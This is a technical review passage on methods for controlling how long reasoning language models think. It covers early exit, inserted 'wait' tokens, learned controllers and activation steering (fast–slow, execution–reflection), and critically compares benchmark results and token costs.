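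Other groups have had less success with DEER. Yang and colleagues found that it raised a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 86.0% to 87.4%, while Xia and colleagues found that it lowered the same model's score from 92.6% to 77.8%. Yang and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which may have left more traces stuck in loops that early exit could end. That could explain why Xia and colleagues saw no gain, but it is unlikely to explain an almost 15-point loss. Even perfect stopping gained only about two points on MATH-500 in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so large improvements from a practical rule on that benchmark deserve some suspicion.

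Overconfidence is part of the trouble with Qwen3 models. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), DEER's original set-up requires these models both to be confident in the trial answer and to write the closing marker after it. On MATH-500, using the marker alone gave higher accuracy than using confidence alone.

The trial answers also take time. Yang and colleagues measured 43% to 47% less delay using a basic software library, but Xia and colleagues found that with software built for serving many requests at once, DEER produced only about half as many tokens per second as normal generation. On MATH-500, DEER cut the 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by 53%, so at that speed it would take 0.47 / 0.5 = 94% of the normal time. It cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by only 10%, so it would take 0.90 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as long as normal.

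### When closing the block does not end the reasoning

Budget forcing and early exit both rely on the model to stop reasoning once the program closes its thinking block. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested whether it does by looking for responses in which the model later wrote a second closing marker, as if it had still been thinking. With DEER, this happened in 33.9% of QwQ-32B's responses and 16.3% of a distilled 14-billion-parameter model's, but in only 1.3% of Qwen3-14B's.

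On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model never wrote a second closing marker when it had closed the thinking block itself, but it did so about 40% of the time when DEER had removed more than 90% of the reasoning. The text before the second marker contained words such as "Wait", and it tended to be longer when early exit had removed more reasoning. On AIME, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens, compared with 463 for the answer that followed. Counting only the tokens inside the thinking block would therefore overstate a controller's savings.

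Some of this hidden reasoning is useful. Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the first marker, which requires access to its internals. Among the 99 MATH-500 responses that had resumed reasoning, this cut the median or average length of what followed from 1,678 tokens to 777, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. The model had apparently resumed because it needed more reasoning to answer.

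### Scheduling "wait" with AlphaOne

AlphaOne, Zhang, Dong and colleagues' own method, adds "wait" often at the beginning of a trace and less often later. (Penalising such words does the opposite and suppresses checks.) The user first runs the model on ten questions to find its average thinking length, N, and then chooses a multiplier, α, which the researchers set to 1.4. The schedule ends at T = α × N tokens. Until then, the program may add "wait" at each paragraph break, with a probability that falls steadily:

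probability of adding "wait" after t tokens = 1 − t / T

If the average length is 5,000 tokens, T is 7,000. The probability is 75% after 1,750 tokens and 25% after 5,250. From 7,000 tokens on, whenever the model writes "wait", the program replaces it with the closing marker. Apart from the ten trial questions, the method requires extra computation only for the tokens it adds.

Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. Lowering the probability of adding a "wait" over time worked better than raising it, so the best schedule was slow thinking first and fast thinking later, the reverse of the usual account of human thought. The forced ending is essential because the model had trouble stopping after so many "waits". With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC 2023, accuracy was 57.5% without any control, 47.5% with the added "waits" alone, and 70.0%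 with the forced ending as well.

These tests used the 8,192-token limit, though, so much of the gain may come from making the model answer before reaching it. The added "waits" might contribute little if the model had enough tokens to finish. The schedule also depends on a single average. If the ten trial questions happen to be easy, T will be too small for the hard ones, and the first "wait" after T will end the reasoning on them too early. Models that do not use "wait" to begin a check would need a different word.

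### Controllers that follow the trace

A second model can steer the reasoning based on the trace so far. In Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering (ACTS), introduced by Xia and colleagues in June 2026, a controller with 4 billion parameters reads the trace and the remaining share of the token budget after each paragraph. It chooses one of seven strategies (understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarise or conclude) and writes the opening words of the next step, such as "Wait, let me verify". The reasoning model continues from those words, and its weights do not change.

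The controller learned first from DeepSeek-R1's traces, in which another model had labelled each step, and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on b, the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the model overspends:

reward for a correct answer = 1 + 0.5 × min(b, 0)

reward for a wrong answer = −0.5 × |b|

A correct answer that overspends by 20% earns 0.9. A wrong answer with 60% of the budget unused earns −0.3, which discourages the controller from giving up early on a hard problem. (In practice, deviations of up to 10% carry no penalty.)

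The user sets the budget. With Qwen3-8B, ACTS used 20% to 37% fewer tokens on five benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points. With the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 8.7 points on AIME but fell by 7.4 on MATH-500. Because the controller also uses computation, the total was about 74% of normal with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but 99% with the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which is smaller than its controller. Large budgets can also be counterproductive. Tripling the smallest model's budget on GPQA raised the share of "explore" steps from 25% to 42%, and the model could not make good use of them.

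SOMA, the system in which the fast model Jev monitors a trace for repeated checking, intervenes much less often. Qian and colleagues used 200 separate questions to choose its main setting, the threshold for ending the reasoning. They picked the lowest threshold that turned the fewest right answers wrong. For Qwen3-8B, this was 0.25, low enough that a single reading of 0.57 after the reminder ends the reasoning. On part of the test data, reminders alone reduced Qwen3-8B's token use by 16%, and the full system reduced it by 42%.

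SOMA's run-time overhead is hard to judge. An average AIME trace under its control would need roughly 30 to 45 calls to Jev, a paid service that reads up to 2,048 tokens per call. Qian and colleagues left these tokens out of their counts and did not measure the delay the calls add. A mistaken takeover is also final, because the reasoning model cannot reopen its thinking.

Their comparison of methods on Qwen3-8B shows where each one saves tokens:

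| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 95.2% | 2,277 | 66.7% | 16,719 |
| Budget forcing | 95.3% | −1% | 55.0% | −32% |
| DEER | 94.2% | −62% | 55.0% | −36% |
| SOMA | 95.5% | −42% | 73.3% | −29% |

The AIME scores come from one attempt at each of 60 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

### A budget for easy and hard problems

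Suppose a user has 100 problems, 80 as easy as GSM8K and 20 as hard as AIME, and can afford about 410,000 tokens. Without any control, Qwen3-8B would use 80 × 2,277 = 182,000 tokens on the easy problems and 20 × 16,719 = 334,000 on the hard ones, or 516,000 in total. It would get about 80 × 0.952 + 20 × 0.667 = 89.5 problems right. The same calculation for other plans gives:

| Plan | Tokens on easy problems | Tokens on hard problems | Total | Expected correct |
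|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 182,000 | 334,000 | 516,000 | 89.5 |
| Budget forcing on all | 180,000 | 227,000 | 407,000 | 87.2 |
| DEER on all | 69,000 | 214,000 | 283,000 | 86.4 |
| DEER on easy problems only | 69,000 | 334,000 | 403,000 | 88.7 |
| SOMA on all, without Jev's tokens | 106,000 | 237,000 | 343,000 | 91.1 |

Budget forcing meets the budget, but almost all the tokens it saves come from hard problems, because few traces on easy problems reach the limit. Using DEER only on the easy problems uses about as many tokens and gets 1.5 more problems right, since it removes reasoning where it is least needed.

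That plan requires sorting the problems first, but the sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If five of the 20 hard problems were put in the easy group, DEER would save another 30,000 tokens on them and lose 5 × (0.667 − 0.550) = 0.6 correct answers. The plan would still get about 88.1 problems right, using 373,000 tokens. SOMA looks better than either and needs no sorting, but its lead over having no control comes mainly from its AIME score, and the user would also have to pay for Jev.

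## Steering between fast and slow thinking

Editing the text of a reasoning trace can shorten or prolong the reasoning, but it gives little control over how carefully the model works through each step. Steering affects that more directly. In the most detailed study, *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in activation space that runs from slow to fast thinking. They varied the steering strength along it, first between runs and then from token to token.

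### The first word of a trace

The researchers first sorted a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to MATH-500 by length. The 100 shortest averaged 263 tokens and consistently opened with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and opened with "Okay" or "Alright".

Easy questions might lead to both short answers and different openings, so the researchers tested the effect of the opening word by making every trace start with "To" and changing nothing else. Across AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, token use fell 5.4-fold for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3-fold for a 32-billion-parameter one, which shows that the opening word affects length. But the models kept only 60% and 68% of their usual accuracy, respectively.

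Lin and colleagues call a direct style of reasoning fast thinking and a style full of planning and checks slow thinking. One of their examples asks for the greatest integer x that makes |6x² − 47x + 15| a prime number. In both the trace that begins with "To" and the normal trace, the model factors the expression into (3x − 1)(2x − 15), works through the same four cases and reaches 8. In the normal trace, it then tries more than a dozen other values of x, most of them smaller than 8 and so irrelevant. Lin and colleagues could not explain why one word has so much influence. Perhaps the model learned two kinds of solution that start differently, and the first word makes one kind of continuation much more likely.

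### Extracting the fast–slow vector

A forced opening word offers only two settings. To get a continuous one, the researchers computed a vector for each layer as follows:

1. They sampled a fast and a slow response to each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, and kept the roughly 6,000 pairs in which both were correct.
2. They kept the first two steps of each fast trace, and cut the slow trace at the step that brought it closest to the same length.
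3. They ran both openings through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of each.
4. For half of a sample of 4,000 pairs, they subtracted the slow activation from the fast one. For the other half, they subtracted the fast from the slow.
5. They found the direction along which these differences vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component, and flipped it if necessary so that it pointed from slow to fast.

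Using only correct responses keeps the vector from simply pointing from wrong answers to right ones. The vector comes from the openings because the first token alone would mostly capture the difference between the words "To" and "Okay". Whole traces would include signals that a trace is about to end, so steering might make the model stop early instead of reasoning more directly. They also differ greatly in length, so the vector would pick up position as well as style.

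The researchers also tried steering vectors taken from the first token and from the end of the whole trace. On GPQA, at a strength of 8, the first-token vector cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 6,189 tokens to 4,872, the end-of-trace vector cut them to 5,326, and the standard vector cut them to 3,712. Accuracy also fell most with the standard vector at that strength, so its effect is stronger, but it isn't clearly better at balancing length and accuracy.

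Taking the differences in both orders is necessary because principal component analysis first subtracts the average. Suppose the fast-minus-slow differences for four pairs are (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). Subtracting their average, (4, 0), leaves only the second number, so the analysis would miss the direction all four pairs share. Reversing the last two differences gives (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, −1) and (−4, 1). These average to zero and vary most along the first number, which is the shared direction.

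On 2,000 other pairs, the vectors from late layers told fast-minus-slow differences from slow-minus-fast ones almost perfectly. The researchers steered those layers, after also checking how steadily length and accuracy responded on MATH problems. They used layers 19 to 27 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 26 to 35 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, 44 to 63 of 64 in the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and 49 to 63 of 64 in QwQ-32B. The final layer stayed as it was, to keep the output stable. At every token, each chosen layer applies:

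h ← h + α × v

Here v is the layer's vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α makes the model think faster, and a negative α makes it think more slowly.

The direction may not be hard to find. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), a vector computed from a single pair of long and short traces could lengthen or shorten the same 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on GSM8K while maintaining accuracy, though GSM8K is an easy test.

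### Constant steering on four models

Lin and colleagues tried steering strengths from −6 to 16, with eight responses per question and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, averaged over four tests.

| Model | α = 16 | α = 4 | α = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | −11.2 points, −60% tokens | −1.12 points, −15% tokens | +1.69 points, +21% tokens |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | −24.9 points, −82% tokens | −3.27 points, −26% tokens | +1.98 points, +32% tokens |
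| QwQ-32B | −3.40 points, −24% tokens | −0.17 points, −11% tokens | +1.05 points, +10% tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.12 points, −19% tokens | −1.35 points, −6% tokens | +1.15 points, +8% tokens |

As the steering strength α rises, the steps turn into plain derivations, and as it falls below zero, the model checks its work and backtracks more often. The same α affects models very differently, so a user would have to calibrate it separately for each one. At α = 16, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 69.2% to 21.7%, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size, lost only 5.5 points.

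Slowing down raised accuracy by an average of 0.51, 1.46 and 1.17 points at α = −2, −4 and −6. These gains are small, and on AIME, where each score comes from 240 responses, a change of two or three points could easily be chance. However, at α = −4, accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and test and stayed the same in the other. The pairings aren't independent, since all four models answered the same questions, but chance alone would rarely produce gains this consistent. Responses at α = −4 used about 18% more tokens on average, and those at −6 used even more without any further gain in accuracy.

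Adding "Wait" to finished responses was a worse way to lengthen them. After three additions, average accuracy was 0.28 to 2.27 points lower for all four models, and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model used an extra 8,052 tokens per response.

Fast steering also beat budget forcing, by 8.2 to 11.4 points on average, but the test setup favoured steering. For each question, the researchers capped the budget-forced trace at the average length of the steered responses, then allowed ten tokens for the answer. This cap typically left budget forcing with fewer tokens than steering and cut off long traces partway, while the steered model could finish a short solution.

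### Changing the strength within a trace

Constant steering treats an obvious line of algebra and the crucial step of a proof alike. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that rises where the reasoning is hard. Their signal compares the final layer's prediction of the next token with the predictions that earlier layers would make if their activations went straight to the output. The idea is that a hard token needs more processing in the late layers, so the prediction changes more on the way:

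difficulty score = average, over the earlier layers, of the divergence between early and final predictions

They measure this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 for predictions with no tokens in common. If an early layer gives two tokens 50% each and the final layer gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.10.

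The controller keeps the last eight scores and calculates:

threshold = average of the eight scores + λ × their standard deviation

The researchers set λ to 2.0 for the two smaller models and 1.5 for the two larger ones. When a token's score is above the threshold, the controller sets α to −4. Otherwise it raises α by 2, up to a maximum of 4.

Suppose the last eight scores are 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.08. Their average is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.015, so with λ = 2 the threshold is 0.13. The next token, "Wait", scores 0.20, so the controller slows the model down. If no other token crosses the threshold, the next five tokens have strengths of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The high score also enters the window and raises the threshold to about 0.185. A following token that scores 0.15 therefore doesn't count as difficult, though it would have before "Wait". The rule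 reacts to sudden rises in the score and soon adapts to a passage that is difficult throughout.

Slowing down for so few tokens can still matter if they come at a turning point. In one AIME problem, the model had to count the sets of positive integers whose largest element is a, and it left out the set containing only a. It corrected the mistake when the controller slowed it down at "Wait", but kept the wrong count when the researchers held α at 4. The researchers chose this case themselves as a turning point, so it illustrates how the method can help without establishing how often it does.

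Across four models and four tests, adaptive steering raised accuracy by an average of 1.26 points and used 8.56% fewer tokens. The table gives simple averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | No steering | Constant α = 4 | Constant α = −4 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 58.0%, 8,933 tokens | 56.9%, 7,765 tokens | 59.4%, 10,810 tokens | 59.7%, 7,944 tokens |
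| Distilled Qwen 32B | 69.1%, 7,993 tokens | 64.5%, 5,845 tokens | 71.8%, 10,516 tokens | 69.8%, 6,843 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 75.7%, 10,438 tokens | 76.1%, 9,423 tokens | 77.8%, 11,465 tokens | 76.7%, 9,822 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.7%, 11,596 tokens | 73.6%, 10,868 tokens | 75.0%, 12,396 tokens | 75.3%, 11,026 tokens |

On the two larger models, constant slow steering was more accurate than adaptive steering, by about two points and one point, but it used 54% and 17% more tokens.

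To test whether the timing of the slowdowns was responsible for the gain, the researchers compared their rule with one that chose a strength of −4 or 4 with equal probability at every token. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the random rule was 0.3 to 1.3 points less accurate and used 24% to 34% more tokens. But its average strength is zero, while the adaptive rule returns to 4 soon after each slowdown, so the two differ in average speed as well as timing. A fairer control would use the adaptive rule's own strengths in random order.

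Steering a random share of responses at α = 4 and leaving the rest unsteered would give results on a straight line between the table's columns for α = 4 and no steering. At the same token use, the adaptive version is 0.8 to 3.2 points more accurate than this mixture, depending on the model, so changing the strength within a trace does seem to help.

The method is sensitive to its settings, though. With the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, raising λ from 1.5 to 2.0 lowered the AIME 2024 score from 70.7% to 64.4%, below the unsteered 69.2%. The choice of earlier layers also matters. On AMC problems, which the researchers used to choose the layers, layers 22 to 42 raised that model's accuracy from 88.1% to 88.8%, but either of the other two ranges lowered it to about 87%.

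### Confidence as the signal

ReBalance, the method that Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, introduced, sets the strength from the model's confidence. For each step of n tokens, it takes the highest probability that the model gives to any token at each position:

confidence of a step = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

It also measures how much this confidence varies over the last two steps. Low, unstable confidence counts as a sign of overthinking, in which the model wavers between approaches. High, stable confidence counts as a sign of underthinking, in which it commits to one approach too soon. The researchers collected steps of both kinds from 500 MATH problems, averaged the activations of each group in one late layer, and subtracted the underthinking average from the overthinking one. A positive strength therefore pushes the model to explore more,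 the reverse of Lin and colleagues' convention. At the first token of each step, the strength is:

α = B × tanh(c − τ)

Here c is the current confidence, τ is a high-confidence threshold, and B is a multiplier that changes when the step looks like overthinking or underthinking. Because tanh is nearly linear near zero, the strength is about B × (c − τ) when c is close to τ. Suppose τ is 0.90. A step with a confidence of 0.75 gives a strength of about −0.15 × B, which pushes the model to commit. A step with a confidence of 0.97 gives about +0.07 × B, which pushes it to consider alternatives.

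Across six maths tests and four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, ReBalance cut token use by 2.6% to 35.4%, and accuracy never fell. The largest accuracy gains, of ten points, came on AIME and AMC, small tests where ten points is only three or four problems. On GPQA, which has more questions, accuracy rose by 4.1 to 6.6 points with 15% to 30% fewer tokens.

The push towards exploration seems important on hard problems. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench fell from 43.9% to 39.4%, while its token use fell by only 1%. Its score on GSM8K barely changed. Constant steering again involved a trade-off between accuracy and length, and a strength of +3 made QwQ-32B's responses 147% longer.

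Confidence can be misleading, as it can in the early-exit method DEER, because a few low-confidence tokens barely lower the overall confidence of a long step.

### Remaining length as the signal

DyCon, from an overlapping team, reads activations but does not change them. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, recorded the activation at the end of each step on 600 MATH problems, along with the number of thinking tokens still to come. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a rescaled version of the remaining length, r:

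d = (ln(1 + r) − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of ln(1 + r) in the data. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, these are 0 and 9.70, so 100 remaining tokens give d = 0.48, 1,000 give 0.71 and 10,000 give 0.95. The logarithm stops a few extremely long traces from dominating the fit. The formula explained 64% to 80% of the variation in d, depending on the model.

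When d is low, DyCon makes reflection words such as "wait" less likely. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, and m is the amount by which a reflection word's score exceeds the average. The method subtracts:

penalty = (1 − d) × m, if d is below a threshold

penalty = (1 − d) × √m, otherwise

Suppose "wait" scores 16 above the average and the threshold is 0.5. At d = 0.8, the penalty is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which reduces the odds of "wait" relative to an unpenalised token to 45% of their original value. At d = 0.3, the penalty is 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, which practically rules the word out.

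DyCon cut token use by 4% to 41% on six maths tests with four models, while accuracy changed by −0.2 to +6.7 points. Replacing d with a constant lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to 33.3%. The constant version also used 29% fewer tokens than the adaptive one, so it suppressed reflection more strongly overall, which may explain part of the drop.

Tu and colleagues also retested Lin and colleagues' method on the 7-billion-parameter model. It lowered the MATH-500 score from 92.0% to 90.0% with 29% fewer tokens, and the GSM8K score from 90.6% to 86.4% with 61% fewer. The 29% reduction is much closer to what Lin and colleagues got from constant fast steering (18% at α = 4 and 34% at α = 8) than from adaptive steering (8%), so the retest is only weak evidence against adaptive steering.

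The scores in these papers are hard to compare because their decoding settings differ. Without any control, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.8% on GPQA in the ReBalance tests, 38.4% in the DyCon tests and 46.6% in Lin and colleagues' tests. ReBalance raised its model's score to 39.4%, still well below Lin and colleagues' starting score.

### Progress through the trace

DyCon predicts how many tokens are left. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, instead estimated what share of the trace the model has already written. They labelled each token with its relative position, so that token 500 of a 2,000-token trace has the label 0.25, and fitted a vector θ whose product with the last layer's activation comes as close as possible to that label:

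predicted progress = θ · h

A small neural network did no better than this linear formula, but one that also used earlier activations did better. The fit used two distilled models and 30 problems each from MATH-500 and GSM8K.

The same vector can steer the model. Adding α × θ to the activation raises the predicted progress by α × |θ|², where |θ| is the vector's length. If the prediction is 0.30 and |θ|² is 0.002, setting α to 100 raises the prediction to 0.50, so the activation looks like one from halfway through the trace. As in Lin and colleagues' method, a positive α speeds the model up. But the change comes after all the attention layers, so it directly affects only the choice of the next token and influences later tokens only through the text.

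In one example, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model was asked to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. Without steering, its output still expressed doubt after 2,048 tokens. At α = 100, it reached the right answer, 720, in 806 tokens. On their project page, Eisenstadt and colleagues report that steering sometimes produced the same correct answer with up to six times fewer tokens. These are the best cases, and a user would need to know how accuracy changes over a whole test set.

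The experiment suggests that the vector can influence how soon the model concludes, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model uses an internal estimate of its progress. Late tokens also differ from early ones in content, so a direction linked to summing up and stating answers would predict position and shorten traces just as well.

Other studies support the finding that position is readable, but they also suggest limits on using it for control. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided traces into ten equal parts and found that a linear formula could recover the part from the activation, but less well in longer traces, where shortening would be most useful. Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, found that activations follow a curve that makes one full turn over the reasoning. If so, a single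 fixed direction would match the direction of progress only along part of the curve.

A model's activations contain some information about the length of its reasoning even before it writes anything. Yue and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which a linear formula predicted the number of thinking tokens from the activations on the question.

### Learned controllers and other directions

All of the rules above are handwritten. In *Learning to Ponder*, He and Tang (2025) instead trained a controller with under a million parameters, which reads the activation and either lets the model write the next token or first adds a vector that represents deliberate thinking, in progressively smaller steps. The training reward favours accuracy and penalises computation. He and Tang report 30% to 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, with accuracy maintained or improved. *SAT* (2026) also uses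 a learned judge, a model with 30 million parameters that estimates the difficulty of each step from patterns in the confidence. It then uses a text tag to change the style of the next step, so it needs no steering vector.

A controller can also vary the steering strength to help a model explore different solutions. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) steer a step only if the model is unusually uncertain about the step's first token, and they steer the whole step more strongly when the uncertainty is greater. They choose at random among vectors that point towards useful next steps, so that repeated attempts differ. With four attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 86.7% of AIME 2024 problems at least once, compared with 76.7% without steering.

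*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the activations of efficient steps cluster in one region. Its method moves activations back into that region when they leave it, rather than steering along a single fast–slow direction.

### Do the signals measure difficulty?

Several of these papers call their signal "difficulty", but what they measure is something easier to observe.

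| Method | What the signal measures | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | How much the next-token prediction changes between layers | The kinds of word that score highest, and random changes of strength |
| ReBalance | How sure the model is of its tokens, and how much this varies | Questions that a shortening method still got right or newly got wrong |
| DyCon | How many thinking tokens are left | The real remaining length, and MATH difficulty levels in plots |
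| Eisenstadt and colleagues | The share of the trace already written | The real position |
| He and Tang | Whatever helped the controller earn reward in training | Problem difficulty, with a reported correlation |

Lin and colleagues' highest-scoring tokens include "Wait", "Alternatively", "equals" and "multiply". These often begin a check or a calculation, so the signal may partly detect the kind of step rather than how hard it is. The researchers did not compare the scores with how often the model fails.

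ReBalance's check is closer to what a controller needs because it links the confidence signal to the results of cutting reasoning, though only for whole traces and not for individual steps. ReBalance examined questions that a model got right on its own but wrong after another method had shortened its reasoning. Confidence was persistently high in those shortened traces, and it varied more in shortened traces that were still correct.

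DyCon's predicted difficulty agrees almost perfectly with a "ground truth", and both are 0.65 for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500. But this ground truth appears to be the actual remaining length on the same scale, so the agreement shows that DyCon predicts length well. DyCon compares activations with human difficulty ratings only in plots. Activations from problems at MATH's five levels tend to lie in different regions, but DyCon doesn't measure how well they separate.

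Reasoning length is a poor measure of difficulty when overthinking is worst. QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer to 2 plus 3 after 39 of its 901 tokens. With 862 tokens left, DyCon's formula would rate the difficulty at that point as 0.65 on the scale for QwQ-32B, above the GSM8K average of 0.61, so DyCon would suppress further checks less than on a typical school word problem. Tu and colleagues removed traces with redundant reasoning from the data they used to fit the formula, but DyCon then performed worse.

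A controller should slow reasoning down where doing so improves the final answer. It may not need a true measure of difficulty, because more thought doesn't help with some hard steps. Researchers could test whether a score is useful for control by stopping traces at points where it is high and where it is low, generating several fast and several slow continuations from each point, and comparing their accuracy. If slow continuations help more at the high-scoring points, the score is useful even if it doesn't measure difficulty.

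## Steering between execution and reflection

The fast–slow direction changes the model's whole style of reasoning. A narrower method changes only the kind of step that comes next, so the model still derives its answer in full but checks its work or switches approach less often. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this type.

### Labelling steps and building the vector

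The researchers had a model solve 1,000 problems from the MATH training set and split each reasoning trace at its blank lines. A program then labelled each step by its wording:

- A transition step begins with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another way" or "another approach".
- A reflection step begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure", "let me check" or "seems right".
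- Every other step is an execution step.

Here is an invented trace for the question of how many divisors 36 has. The two-number activations are also invented.

| Step | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 36 is 2² × 3². | Execution | (5, 1) |
| So it has (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 9 divisors. | Execution | (6, 2) |
| Wait, does that include 1? | Reflection | (2, 5) |
| Yes, when both exponents are 0. | Execution | (4, 3) |
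| Alternatively, list them: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18, 36. | Transition | (1, 7) |
| That is 9 again, so the answer seems right. | Reflection | (3, 6) |

The fourth step finishes a check but contains no keyword, so it counts as execution, which shows how rough these labels can be.

SEAL records the activation at the blank line after each step, where the model has processed the whole step and is about to choose the first word of the next. It then computes:

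v = average(execution) − average(reflection and transition)

In the example, the averages are (5, 2) and (2, 6), so v is (3, −4). When the model solves a new problem, SEAL changes the activation only at blank lines:

h ← h + α × v

A positive steering strength α pushes the model towards execution, and the researchers used α = 1 in their main tests. If the activation at a later break is (3, 5), it becomes (6, 1), which is close to the execution average, so the next step is more likely to continue the derivation.

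The researchers averaged the activations of reflection and transition steps together because they were similar in the deeper layers, where execution steps formed a separate group. They steered layer 20 of 28 in two distilled Qwen models and layer 55 of 64 in QwQ-32B-Preview. Adding the vector takes almost no time, and on 50 MATH-500 problems, the smallest model's average response time fell from 113 seconds to 70.

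### Results on mathematics and code

| Model and test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 67.0%, 4,526 tokens | 78.0%, 3,154 tokens |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 85.8%, 3,389 tokens | 89.4%, 2,661 tokens |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 | 90.4%, 2,113 tokens | 91.0%, 1,716 tokens |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 18.5%, 8,205 tokens | 28.5%, 6,923 tokens |
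| Distilled Qwen 7B, LiveCodeBench | 44.5%, 6,856 tokens | 51.7%, 5,974 tokens |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, LiveCodeBench | 62.5%, 6,016 tokens | 63.5%, 5,309 tokens |

QwQ-32B-Preview solved only three more problems on MATH-500. On the hard subset (levels 4 and 5), its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.5%, a loss of about three problems. Either change could be due to chance, but the model used 17% to 19% fewer tokens.

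The smaller models' large gains depend on using a baseline that always took the most likely next token. With random sampling, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 79.9% to 81.6% on MATH-500. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran SEAL with a limit of 32,768 tokens in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.6%.

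The vectors in the table all come from mathematics, so the coding results suggest that the difference between deriving and rechecking is similar in mathematics and coding. A vector from coding traces worked less well on LiveCodeBench, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 23.8%, compared with 28.5% for the mathematics vector. The SEAL researchers think MATH's wider range of problems gives a more general vector.

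They also varied which kind of step they weakened in the 7-billion-parameter model. Weakening only reflection raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 88.6%, and weakening only transitions raised it to 87.8%. Weakening execution lowered accuracy to 65.0%, so the gains don't come from just any change to the activations. Suppressing reflection and transitions more strongly did not always help, which suggests that some of those steps are useful.

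### Why wrong answers contain more reflection

A comparison of right and wrong answers on MATH-500 motivated SEAL. At the same difficulty level, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers contained more steps of every kind than its right answers. The researchers attribute most of the increase to reflection and transitions, because several execution steps usually follow each one. They suggest that this extra reasoning may distract the model and lower its accuracy.

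Difficulty could explain both reflection and mistakes, as it could the link between switching and wrong answers, because problems at the same level can differ in how hard they are for a particular model. A mistake can also cause reflection, for example when it produces a contradiction that the model tries to resolve.

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found evidence that difficulty partly explains the link between reflection and wrong answers. They sorted school arithmetic questions by how often a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered them correctly. Reflection made up 37.5% of steps on the hard questions and 25.8% on the easy ones. Within each group, accuracy was unrelated to the share of reflection, but sorting by accuracy reduces its variation within groups, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The model was also less certain about its next tokens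 in the steps just before a reflection, so uncertainty may lead to both reflection and wrong answers.

Models don't always reflect more on harder problems, however. *First Try Matters* (2025) measured reflection by the number of candidate answers in a trace, and found more of it on the easier of several mathematics datasets.

A better test changes the amount of reflection while keeping the questions the same. Yan and colleagues did this by applying a vector at the first token of each step. The vector points towards reflection, so a negative strength suppresses reflection, which is the reverse of SEAL's convention. The table gives their MATH-500 results, averaged over ten runs.

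| Model | Strength −0.96 | No steering | Strength +0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 82.1%, 2,738 tokens | 86.0%, 4,001 tokens | 86.9%, 6,018 tokens |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 89.2%, 2,247 tokens | 91.4%, 3,315 tokens | 91.9%, 5,789 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 92.7%, 2,993 tokens | 93.1%, 3,786 tokens | 93.1%, 5,029 tokens |

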